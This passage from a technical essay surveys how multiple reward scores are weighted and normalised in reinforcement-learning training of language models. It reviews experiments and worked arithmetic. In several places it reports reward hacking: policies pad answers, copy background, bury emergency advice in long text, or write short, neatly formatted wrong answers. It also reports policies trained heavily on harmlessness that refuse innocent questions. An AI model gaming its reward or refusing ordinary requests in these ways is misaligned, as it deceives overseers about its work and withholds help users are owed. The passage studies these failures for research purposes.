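| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The win rates come from GPT-4o-mini, which judged the overall quality of the translations. In a similar experiment with Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO policy's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO.

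Much of this advantage disappeared when the researchers repaired the faulty score by adding a large penalty for any output that wasn't in Chinese. The share of such outputs fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, and the win rates were 71.5% and 74.0%. So normalisation helped mainly by preventing a badly designed readability score from dominating the reward.

The NVIDIA paper *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each aspect within the group, multiplies by the weights and adds up the results, as MO-GRPO does with equal weights. It then takes the further step of normalising the totals across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the advantages from growing with the number of aspects.

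The main concern in the GDPO paper is that GRPO discards information. Suppose there are two groups, each with two answers rated yes or no on two aspects. In the first group, one answer passes on one aspect and the other passes on neither. In the second group, one answer passes on both aspects and the other passes on neither. GRPO gives the two groups identical advantages because it divides by the standard deviation of the total reward. Before the batch step, GDPO's advantages are twice as large in the second group as in the first.

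Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, in which a model has to call the right software function in a set format. Averaged over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 32.8% accuracy and used the correct format in 80.7% of cases with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. The gains for a model with three billion parameters were smaller. GRPO without the division never learnt the format. The wider range of the correctness score (−3 to 3, compared with 0 to 1 for format) may have contributed, but ordinary GRPO learnt the format from the same scores.

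They also trained models on mathematics with one score for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. On the AIME competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. Both methods made the answers much shorter, but GDPO did so with almost no loss of accuracy.

In the same setting with a larger model, reducing the stated weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, under either method. The number of overlong answers clearly rose only at 0.25. One likely reason is that the model soon learnt to keep nearly all its answers within the limit, so the length scores hardly varied and changing their weight had little effect on training.

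Other researchers have since taken up GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent, and *APE* (2026) uses it for a model that improves prompts for image generation. A comparison by a different team gives a more mixed picture of its benefits. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, used GDPO and GRPO as baselines for their own method and measured how often three models called tools correctly:

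| | GRPO, two aspects | GDPO, two aspects | GRPO, three aspects | GDPO, three aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.5% | 50.9% | 47.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 61.2% | 61.6% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 57.1% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 60.7% |

With two aspects, correctness and length, GDPO did no better than GRPO overall. When format was added as a third aspect, GDPO clearly outperformed GRPO for two of the three models. Results varied by several points between runs, so the small differences are weak evidence that either method is better.

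### When normalising amplifies noise

Dividing by the standard deviation rescales noise in the same way as real differences in quality. Suppose the answers in a group are equally clear and their clarity scores differ by 0.03 only because the judge is inconsistent. This noise accounts for 1% of the reward's variance when the raw scores are added, but half of it after normalisation.

Yes-or-no scores have a similar problem. If 8 of 16 answers pass on an aspect, the normalised scores for a pass and a fail are 2 points apart. If 15 pass, the gap is 4.1 points. A large penalty for a rare failure is useful when the failure is real, but if the judge has made a mistake, the penalty pushes the policy strongly away from a good answer.

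Fan's experiment supports this worry, since dividing by small gains made the rankings worse. It doesn't directly test MO-GRPO or GDPO, which divide by the spread of the scores rather than the gain. Gain and spread are often correlated, but a criterion that the judge scores erratically can have a small gain and a wide spread, and normalising would then reduce its influence. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence can be a problem when reward models differ in reliability. They suggest adding weights that express confidence in each score, but leave the choice of those weights to future work.

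Nemotron 3 Nano's length score, which is also relative to the group, has the same weakness. Answers of 200, 201 and 202 words receive the same adjustments as answers of 200, 400 and 600 words.

A developer can avoid some of this by dividing by a fixed standard deviation, measured once on a large sample of answers. Clarity then has little influence in a group of equally clear answers and more in a group where clarity varies. Ichihara and colleagues tried fixed values from an earlier translation dataset. The policy again avoided sacrificing accuracy for readability, though MO-GRPO did slightly better. They concluded that a reasonable scale mattered more than normalising within each group. But fixed values can become outdated as the policy changes, and they may not suit a different kind of text.

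### The list of aspects as a hidden weight

When the weights are equal and the normalisation is perfect, the developer still decides which aspects to include. Including nearly the same quality twice roughly doubles its weight.

Dawes describes a case from Denver, where the police wanted new handgun ammunition and their critics feared more deadly injuries. Policymakers agreed to judge bullets on stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders, but couldn't agree on weights. The researchers Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets, and their scores for the two risks were almost interchangeable, so equal weights had in effect put a third of the weight on stopping power and two thirds on avoiding harm.

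McClelland's analysis of the same bullets shows how much this could matter. With one score for stopping power and one for avoiding injury, only three of the 80 bullets could rank first, whatever the weights. The least harmful ranks first if the weight on stopping power is below 0.33, a compromise ranks first between 0.33 and 0.54, and the most powerful ranks first above 0.54. The developer of a list could truthfully say that all its weights were equal and still select any of the three, depending on how many times the list included each quality. Listing each quality once gives stopping power a weight of 0.5 and selects the compromise. Listing stopping power twice and avoidance of harm once gives stopping power 0.67 and selects the most powerful. Listing avoidance of harm three times and stopping power once gives stopping power 0.25 and selects the least harmful.

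MO-GRPO and GDPO don't remove this effect, because they normalise each aspect separately. If two aspects are identical (X), a third is independent of them (Y), and all three are normalised to a variance of 1, the total is 2X + Y and its variance is 4 + 1 = 5. The duplicated quality supplies 80% of that variance. With three copies, it supplies 90%. Closely correlated aspects have nearly the same effect as identical ones. For example, HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness scores would together supply about 80% of the variance if a developer normalised them and added an independent, normalised third aspect.

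Generated rubrics make such duplication likely. If a language model writes six overlapping criteria about accuracy and one about tone, the mean of the seven scores depends mostly on accuracy. The developer may want that, but the number of criteria reflects how many ways the model found to describe a quality, which may not match how much people care about it. A developer can look for near-duplicates by computing the correlations between the scores, then merge them or split one weight among them.

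Some duplication is still useful. When a judge makes mistakes on different answers for two accuracy questions, the two scores together are more reliable than either alone. Averaging them into a single accuracy score with one weight keeps that reliability without doubling the influence of accuracy.

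## When aspects conflict

Some aspects rise and fall together, as helpfulness and correctness do in HelpSteer2. Others conflict, meaning that raising the score on one tends to lower the score on the other. Comparing a set of answers to one prompt in pairs shows whether two aspects conflict. If the aspects are unrelated, the same answer will score higher on both in about half of the pairs. If this happens in clearly fewer than half, the aspects conflict for that set of answers.

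A measured conflict between aspects depends on which answers are in the set and how accurate the scores are, so it can have quite different causes.

In an inherent conflict, no possible answer scores high on both aspects. If someone asks for working instructions for a bomb, an answer can be fully helpful or harmless, but not both. In a sampling conflict, an answer could score high on both, but the policy doesn't produce one. In the medical example, Answer A was correct but rambling and Answer B was short but wrong. A good doctor could write a short, correct answer, but the policy can't learn from an answer it never samples. In a scorer conflict, the policy produces good answers but a scorer rates them wrongly, for example by penalising useful background as irrelevant.

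If a conflict is inherent, the developer has to decide how much of one aspect to give up for the other and set the weights accordingly. A sampling conflict may disappear with a better policy or more varied samples. A scorer conflict needs a better scorer, since new weights would only trade one error for another. To tell them apart, a developer can ask an expert or a stronger model to write an answer that does well on both aspects, such as a peer review with good criticism and good praise, and then have people judge it. If people rate it highly on both aspects and the scorers don't, the conflict comes from the scorers. If people and scorers both rate it highly, the conflict comes from sampling, because the policy wasn't producing such answers. If nobody manages to write one, the conflict is probably inherent.

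### Changing a single weight

An early experiment shows most clearly that the weights steer what a model writes. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to answer questions in a few sentences, using several passages that contained the facts. The model was T5-large, which has about 770 million parameters and is tiny by current standards, so the exact numbers may not carry over to newer models.

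Annotators marked three types of error in the initial model's answers: text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent; wrong or unverifiable facts; and missing information. Wu and colleagues trained a scorer for each type. The relevance scorer splits sentences at commas and semicolons and gives each part +1 if it finds no error and −1 if it finds one. The factuality scorer does the same for whole sentences, and the completeness scorer gives the whole answer one score. The standard weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

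The researchers then changed only the weight on relevance. In the table, relevance is the share of sentence parts in which the scorer detected no error, and factuality is the share of sentences in which it detected no error. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 74.92 |
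| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 98.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 109.63 |

Halving the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 made the answers 46% longer and changed every score. The arithmetic of the reward suggests why. Suppose the policy could add a true sentence in two parts, both of which the relevance scorer marks as irrelevant. The sentence earns 0.5 for factuality and loses the relevance weight once for each part. Ignoring completeness and the KL penalty, it changes the reward by 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 at a weight of 0.4 and by 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1 at a weight of 0.2, so this kind of padding raises the reward only at the lower weight.

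The rise in factuality may overstate how much the answers improved. More than 80% of the factual errors that annotators found were in the part of an answer that directly addressed the question, not in the background. A policy that copies more background from the passages raises the share of correct sentences without getting the direct answer right more often. The factuality scorer also made many of its mistakes on sentences that rephrased the passages, so copying was a safer way to get a high score.

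All three scores come from the models that the policy trained against. ROUGE, the word-overlap formula, is a more independent check. It was highest at the middle weight, though by less than 1.3 points out of 100. The researchers also read 30 examples, and 24 followed the pattern in the table. These results are good evidence that the weights steer the policy, but they don't show which of the three weightings readers would prefer.

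Removing a score altogether had larger effects. These results are for a different set of questions:

| Scores in the reward | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 101.76 |
| No relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179.31 |
| No factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78.08 |
| No completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 93.92 |

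The policy copied long stretches of the passages when it was trained without the relevance score, and it answered directly, ignored the passages and made things up when it was trained without the factuality score. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 had raised factuality, but removing the relevance score lowered factuality, so a developer can't safely extrapolate from a small change in a weight to a large one.

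The scores also moved against each other during training. Factuality rose throughout. Relevance climbed quickly for the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell at first and later recovered. All three eventually levelled off. Stopping the run at step 250 would have produced a policy with a different balance of the three, even with the same weights.

Wu and colleagues suggest that relevance and completeness are opposing goals, like precision and recall. But some of the opposition comes from errors by the relevance scorer, which classified only 69.6% of sentence parts correctly. All 20 of the errors the researchers examined concerned background information, which makes an answer more complete. The experiment can't separate the effect of these errors from a real trade-off between answering the question and explaining the answer.

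### The Pareto front

One answer dominates another if it is at least as good on every aspect and better on at least one. The answers that no other answer dominates form the Pareto front. As McClelland noted, rejecting the other answers requires no weights, but moving from one point on the front to another always lowers the score on at least one aspect. The same definitions apply to policies, using their average scores. Each row of the first table above is an attempt to reach a different point on such a front.

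Some points on the front may be impossible to reach with any choice of weights. Suppose a policy can write three answers, with scores for correctness and relevance of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another, so all three are on the front. If correctness has weight w and relevance has weight 1 − w, the answers earn rewards of w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so one of the extreme answers always earns more than the balanced one.

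Equal weights don't help, because they give the three answers rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, which GRPO turns into advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. The policy therefore learns to avoid the only answer that is both partly correct and partly relevant.

On a graph of the two scores, the balanced answer lies below the straight line between the extremes, so no choice of weights can give it the highest weighted sum. If it scored (0.6, 0.6) instead, it would lie above the line and win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. This limitation is one reason some developers combine scores in other ways, such as with gates and constraints.

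How much this matters depends on whether one judges a policy by its averages or by each answer. A policy that writes (1, 0) half of the time and (0, 1) the other half averages 0.5 on both aspects, which is better than 0.4. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, point out that if policies can be mixed freely like this, the front of average scores has no dents and weighted sums can reach all of it. But each reader receives only one answer, so half of the readers would get a correct answer to some other question, and the other half a relevant answer that is wrong. When aspects are useless without each other, a policy can therefore have higher averages even though none of its answers are useful.

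Even where weights can reach the front, equal changes in a weight may not produce equal movement along it. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, lowering the weight from 0.4 to 0.3 lengthened the answers by 24, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 lengthened them by only 11. A developer who wants a particular balance usually has to train at several weights to find it.

### How the KL penalty changes the stakes

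The KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting model, also limits how much the choice of weights matters. With a penalty of strength β, the policy that maximises the training objective writes answer y with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × exp(R(y) / β)

where π_ref is the reference model and R is the weighted sum. A large β keeps the probabilities near those of the reference model. As β shrinks, the highest-scoring answer takes nearly all of the probability.

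Take the three answers from the last example and suppose that the reference model writes each of them a third of the time. The table gives the probability of the answer that scores (1, 0), first under weights that slightly favour correctness and then under weights that slightly favour relevance:

| β | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 11% |
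| 0.02 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The two sets of weights produce almost the same policy when the penalty is strong, but policies with practically nothing in common when it is weak.

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) proves a general version for any finite set of answers. Suppose a developer trains a policy with one set of weights, but users weigh the aspects differently. If the two sets of weights have different best answers and the penalty is small enough, the policy does strictly worse by the users' weights than a system that picks the best available answer for them. This loss does not disappear as the penalty shrinks further.

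The distinction between predicting and choosing matters more as the penalty weakens, because the policy ends up closer to the single best answer under the reward's weights. Lambert says many developers of reasoning models have switched the penalty off, so the reward's weights probably matter more now than they did in early RLHF. Real training runs stop well short of the theoretical optimum, though, so switching the penalty off won't have its full effect.

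Gans concludes that when priorities vary between users or over time, it is better to keep the model broad and apply the weights when choosing among its outputs, as in best-of-n selection. This takes more computation for every answer, and it works only if at least one of the n outputs is suitable. Where it requires too much computation, Gans recommends a larger penalty as the cautious choice.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

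Researchers have studied this pair more than any other. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues measured how strongly it conflicts. They took a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters that had not yet been trained on any of the aspects, had it answer test prompts, and counted how often two reward models put a pair of its answers in the same order:

| Aspects | Prompts | Pairs ordered the same way |
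|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 26.0% |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 26.1% |
| Humour and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 35.6% |
| Humour and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 38.3% |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | Reddit posts | 43.6% |

The scores for harmlessness and helpfulness oppose each other in about three quarters of pairs, compared with the half expected by chance. The two scores for summaries are nearly unrelated, so there was little trade-off to explore in training.

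The figures for HH-RLHF and BeaverTails are nearly identical, but the prompts differ. BeaverTails consists of harmful requests, for which refusing is often right. HH-RLHF also contains innocent questions, and Lee and colleagues found that policies trained with a high weight on harmlessness refused some of them, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness scorer used in training rewarded these refusals, but a second harmlessness scorer, not used in training, penalised them.

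That is a scorer conflict, and it harmed the trained policies. When the researchers scored the HH-RLHF answers again with the second set of scorers, they found that putting more weight on harmlessness had made the policies worse on both aspects over half of the range. A developer who looked only at the original scores would have seen an ordinary trade-off.

Even when a request is sensitive, helpfulness and harmlessness don't always have to conflict. One BeaverTails prompt asks which animals one can hunt for fun. The policy listed deer, ducks and other game when all the weight was on helpfulness, and refused when all the weight was on harmlessness. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added that hunters should check local laws and get the proper licences. Most people would probably find the last answer about as helpful as the first and no more harmful than the refusal. The 26% figure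 is based on one model's answers, as judged by two fairly small scorers, so it isn't an estimate of how far helpfulness and harmlessness must conflict.

### Training over many weightings

A developer who doesn't know which balance users will want could train a separate policy for every set of weights. Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, instead trains a single policy that takes the weights from its prompt, in a phrase such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, each prompt includes its own randomly drawn weights, and the reward uses the same weights.

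Earlier methods drew weights from a distribution fixed in advance. Lee and colleagues tested three such distributions, and the one concentrated on balanced weights did best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution during training, drawing more often the weights under which the current policy gets the lowest reward. It matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs.

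The researchers compared whole fronts by hypervolume, the area of the graph that a front dominates. For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, MAESTRO reached 10.59, compared with 9.48 for the best of four rival methods. For humour and helpfulness it reached 8.87, compared with 6.98. On summaries, where the scores hardly conflict, it scored about the same as the best rival (1.48 and 1.47). Its fronts were at least as good as those of eleven policies trained separately, and it needed 9 GPU hours instead of 102. It also stayed ahead when the researchers used scorers that were not used in training, which makes it less likely that the policy had simply learnt to exploit its reward models.

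MAESTRO still has the limits of the weighted sum, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, so it may miss answers in a dent of the front. Its way of choosing weights also has a weakness, because a low reward may mean either that the policy needs more practice with those weights or that no answer does well under them. If the available answers score (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the best possible reward is 1 with all the weight on one aspect but only 0.5 with equal weights. The method could then spend a lot of training on balanced weights even though no improvement is possible. Someone still has to decide which weights to put in the prompt.

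### Dropping conflicted samples

Another approach is to ignore the answers on which the aspects disagree. GD2PO is the method for which Liu and colleagues ran the tool-calling comparison of GRPO and GDPO. Like GDPO, it computes a separate advantage for each aspect. A strict version then drops every answer that is above average on one aspect and below average on another. A milder version drops an answer only if most of the signal cancels out, which it measures with the ratio

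|sum of the weighted advantages| / sum of their absolute values

GD2PO keeps an answer with advantages of +1.5 and −0.1, because its ratio of 1.4/1.6, or 0.88, is above the usual threshold of 0.8. It drops an answer with advantages of +1.2 and −0.8, which has a ratio of 0.2. It also makes smaller updates for prompts on which it keeps few answers.

In the medical example, each of the four answers is above average on at least one aspect and below average on another. The strict version would drop all of them, and the policy would learn nothing from that prompt. With equal weights, the milder version would also drop all four at a threshold of 0.8. At 0.5, the threshold that worked best in one of the researchers' tests, it would keep B, C and D and drop only A, the answer that is correct but rambling. Filtering avoids conflicting signals, but it discards the answers that contain the trade-off,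 so the policy gets no guidance on how to make it.

The gains were modest. When the two aspects were correctness and length, the strict version called tools correctly 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points more often than the better of GRPO and GDPO, which is within the typical variation between runs. When the aspects were helpfulness and harmlessness, the average score rose from 5.76 to 5.81 for one model and from 5.60 to 5.70 for another, according to the same reward models used in training.

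Liu and colleagues also tracked how many answers had advantages with opposite signs. In tool calling, this share soon fell for some models and peaked later for others. For helpfulness and harmlessness, it remained substantial throughout training. Opposite signs are weak evidence of conflict, because they are common even when aspects don't conflict. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two unrelated aspects would have opposite signs in half of the answers, and two aspects with a correlation of 0.5 would in about a third.

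### Reconciling gradients

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises a score fastest. Even when two aspects conflict in many individual answers, their gradients, each averaged over a whole batch, can point in broadly the same direction, so a small step can improve both.

*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate gradient for each aspect and combines them according to the angle between them. If the gradients oppose each other, ORPG removes from each the part that works against the other. When one aspect has priority, such as correctness over brevity, ORPG leaves its gradient intact and changes only the other one. If the gradients are compatible, ORPG reduces the difference in their lengths so that the longer one doesn't dominate the sum. The closer their directions, the nearer the result comes to a blend in which a gradient four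 times as long as the other counts only twice as much.

The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters on usefulness and harmlessness, and then switched off parts of the method. The scores are averages over three sets of prompts:

| | Usefulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| GD2PO | 5.168 | 6.458 |
| Separate gradients, simply added | 5.193 | 6.695 |
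| With conflict removal only | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| With balancing of compatible gradients only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| ORPG (both) | 5.589 | 6.904 |

ORPG beat the best rival by 0.415 on usefulness and 0.446 on harmlessness. Most of the gain in usefulness came from evening out the influence of two aspects that already agreed in direction. Hardly any of either gain came from resolving conflicts. The gradients were compatible during most of the training, and in the runs without balancing they never opposed each other. GD2PO did about as well as GDPO here, which fits the suspicion that dropping answers with opposite signs discards useful information. The scores come from learned reward models, so people might see a smaller difference, or none.

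On mathematics, where correctness had priority over length, ORPG raised average accuracy by 1.14 percentage points to 66.7% and shortened the answers by 19%. GRPO, GDPO and GD2PO shortened them far more, but their accuracy fell to between 59% and 61%. ORPG's result shows that at least a moderate reduction in length is possible without losing accuracy.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, reach a similar conclusion with RACO, a method that learns directly from preference pairs, without a reward model. RACO starts from the weighted sum of the gradients and searches nearby for a direction that does more for the aspect that would otherwise improve least. A cap stops the correction from favouring an aspect beyond its stated weight.

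A test of RACO used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, with human judgements of quality as one aspect and brevity as the other. People preferred the longer summary in 60% of the pairs. The test measured how strongly the policy favoured the better summary of each pair, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the weights were 0.8 and 0.2, ordinary weighted training generally improved the favoured aspect at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both.

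On this measure, no method can improve both aspects for a pair in which they disagree. If the policy's preference for the higher-quality summary is 0.7, its preference for the shorter one is 0.3, because the two always add up to 1. Any joint improvement must therefore come from the 40% of pairs in which the shorter summary was also the better one. RACO made better use of those pairs but did not resolve the disagreement in the other 60%. Some of that disagreement may not be real, because 60% is only moderately above the 50% expected if length and quality were unrelated, and human judges tend to favour longer texts.

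## How a weighted sum lets easy aspects make up for hard ones

A weighted sum can train a worse policy even when none of its aspects conflict, because a high score on one aspect can make up for a low score on another. This compensation is often harmless, since a very accurate but slightly dull answer may deserve the same reward as a livelier one with a small error. It does damage when one aspect is essential. For example, when a user has chest pain, dietary advice should not make up for failing to tell them to call an ambulance, however good that advice is.

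### Why cheap aspects come first

Suppose that a judge checks K yes-or-no criteria, and that the policy's answers meet criterion i with probability p_i. The expected reward is

E[R] = (w1 p1 + w2 p2 + ... + wK pK) / (w1 + w2 + ... + wK)

Each criterion adds to the reward at a fixed rate, however hard it is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a correct triage decision (how urgently someone needs care) and a reminder to drink water, which add the same amount when their weights are equal. The policy can already write the reminder, but it often gets the clinical reasoning needed for the triage decision wrong.

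GRPO's sampling adds to the advantage of easy criteria, because a criterion affects an update only if the answers in a group differ on it. If the policy meets a criterion half the time, 99% of groups of eight answers contain both passes and failures, compared with only 15% if it meets the criterion 2% of the time.

The head start should fade, though, once every answer includes the reminder. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorted criteria from easy to hard by how well the untrained model met them, then trained with fixed weights. On general prompts, Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 3.24 to 5.24 out of 10 on the hard criteria and from 9.37 to 9.51 on the easy ones. Part of the rise on the hard criteria is probably regression to the mean, because they were chosen for their low scores, but the model clearly kept learning to meet them.

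Lasting damage therefore requires a further problem. The easy behaviour may harm a quality that the reward doesn't measure, or the policy may stop producing the answers it could learn the hard aspect from. Experiments from 2026 provide an example of each.

### A clinical rubric that made answers worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on medical questions with about 30 criteria each. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge model marked as met. Training ran for 300 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty and was repeated with three random seeds.

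They then scored the policy on HealthBench in two ways. Rubric coverage is its score on each conversation's detailed criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is its score on separate criteria, written by practising physicians and not used in training. These measure whether the answer gets the decision right for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

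Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physicians' criteria, including one against hiding an emergency referral in a long answer.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both measures rather than a clinician. On HealthBench's test for judges, its agreement with physicians' labels was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worse on criteria about how complex an answer should be (0.45 against 0.57), which is a concern when the fault in question is excess detail.

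The incentive was already visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as it moved when they paraphrased an answer. A policy could therefore drop its central advice, name one more relevant item and receive a higher reward.

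To find the cause, they retrained the model with one change at a time:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty with β = 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty with β = 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
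| Weighted sum, revised weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Shortening the answers by 42% hardly improved appropriateness. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may matter for answers shorter than these. But the last three policies wrote longer answers than the shortened ones and still scored higher on appropriateness, so length can't explain their advantage. A strong KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness, mainly by keeping the policy close to where it started, while a weak one reduced coverage and restored almost no appropriateness.

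The revised weights are the most relevant control for a developer choosing weights. The researchers tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical, set the weights of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and gave criteria about needless tests a weight of −1. Appropriateness didn't improve. The critical criteria made up only 13.5% of the list. If the original weights had been equal, tripling them and removing the criteria given zero or negative weights would have raised the critical criteria's share of the positive weight to about 38%, so most of the reward would still have come from other criteria. The researchers chose this single set of weights by hand, so fitted weights might have done better.

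Adding a criterion to every checklist did help. The new criterion required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, and it carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight. With the plain sum, appropriateness rose to 34.2 and coverage to 33.7. The researchers don't count this as part of their method, because the criterion covers nearly what the physicians' criteria check. But the gain is almost as large as that from grouping the original criteria, so a missing aspect explains the damage about as well as compensation between the listed ones.

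### Was it the judge?

A second judge from another company, GPT-5.6-luna, ranked eleven of the models in nearly the same order. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's medical answers over the trained policy's in 66% of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. The damage is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one scorer or of the physicians' criteria.

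The judge used in training may still have contributed. When a related model from the same family scored the answers, appropriateness fell much less, from 78.0 to 69.8. Of the physicians' criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not pass, this model passed 27.5% before the policy was trained and about 45% afterwards. The policy may have learnt to write what judges from that family credit too easily.

Fan and Yoon (2026) tested this kind of mistake in *MetaRubric*. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had another model delete the content the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. With judges like these, a policy can earn points for content it never wrote, and a weighted sum lets those points make up for omissions the judge does catch.

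### Criteria that must hold together

ProRubric, the method in the last row of the table, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, each covering one phase of a clinical protocol. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

group score = q1 × q2 × ... × qn

R = (sum of the weights of the groups that pass) / (sum of all the group weights)

Each q is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and a group's weight is the total weight of its criteria. One training question, from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, had 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Under the plain sum, an answer that fails to list urgent warning signs loses 10 points, or 4%. ProRubric's emergency group has a weight of 59, so an answer that fails it loses 25%.

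Grouping also changes how much each improvement raises the reward. If the criteria in a group are independent, making one of them more likely to hold raises the expected reward in proportion to the chance that all the others hold. In a group of five where each of the other four holds 80% of the time, the gain is 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the group's weight per unit of probability. If one of those four is a hard criterion that holds only 10% of the time, the gain falls to 5%, so improving on the easy criteria adds little reward until the policy is likely to meet the hard one.

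ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, such as "presents the situation as non-urgent" in the emergency group. The judge reads the description and gives the whole group one verdict.

This recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the plain sum had lost, with higher coverage, but the policy remained well below the untrained model on appropriateness. A high score in one group can still make up for a low score in another, so adding material still raises the reward, and the answers were three times as long as before training. With a mild KL penalty (β = 0.01), the ProRubric policy reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the plain-sum policy reached only 27.9 and 27.7.

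A single score from 1 to 10 for the whole checklist did as well as requiring every criterion to hold, and so did a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group. All these rewards have the judge consider several criteria together, which may matter more than requiring every one to hold. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that a single rating trained a better policy than adding up separate verdicts.

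The sum did less harm elsewhere. On a different measure of appropriateness, designed to apply to any subject, it lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The researchers can't yet explain the improvement in writing. Grouping also does worse when breadth is the goal. On ResearchQA, which rewards thorough surveys of the scientific literature, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the plain sum 62.9.

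### Neat, short and wrong

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found a sharper collapse in mathematics. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task well, and "aggregation-induced" refers to their claim that adding up the scores can cause it even when every score is valid. They trained a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters on three scores with equal weights:

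- Accuracy is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise.
- Format is 1 if the reasoning and the answer are inside the right tags and 0 otherwise.
- Length is 1 for up to 2,800 tokens and then falls steadily to 0 at 3,000, the limit for an answer.

Between steps 35 and 40, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. By subtraction, the format and length scores together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2. The policy had learnt to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three points.

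Rules checked all three scores, so the collapse demonstrates how compensation works and has nothing to do with faults in human ratings.

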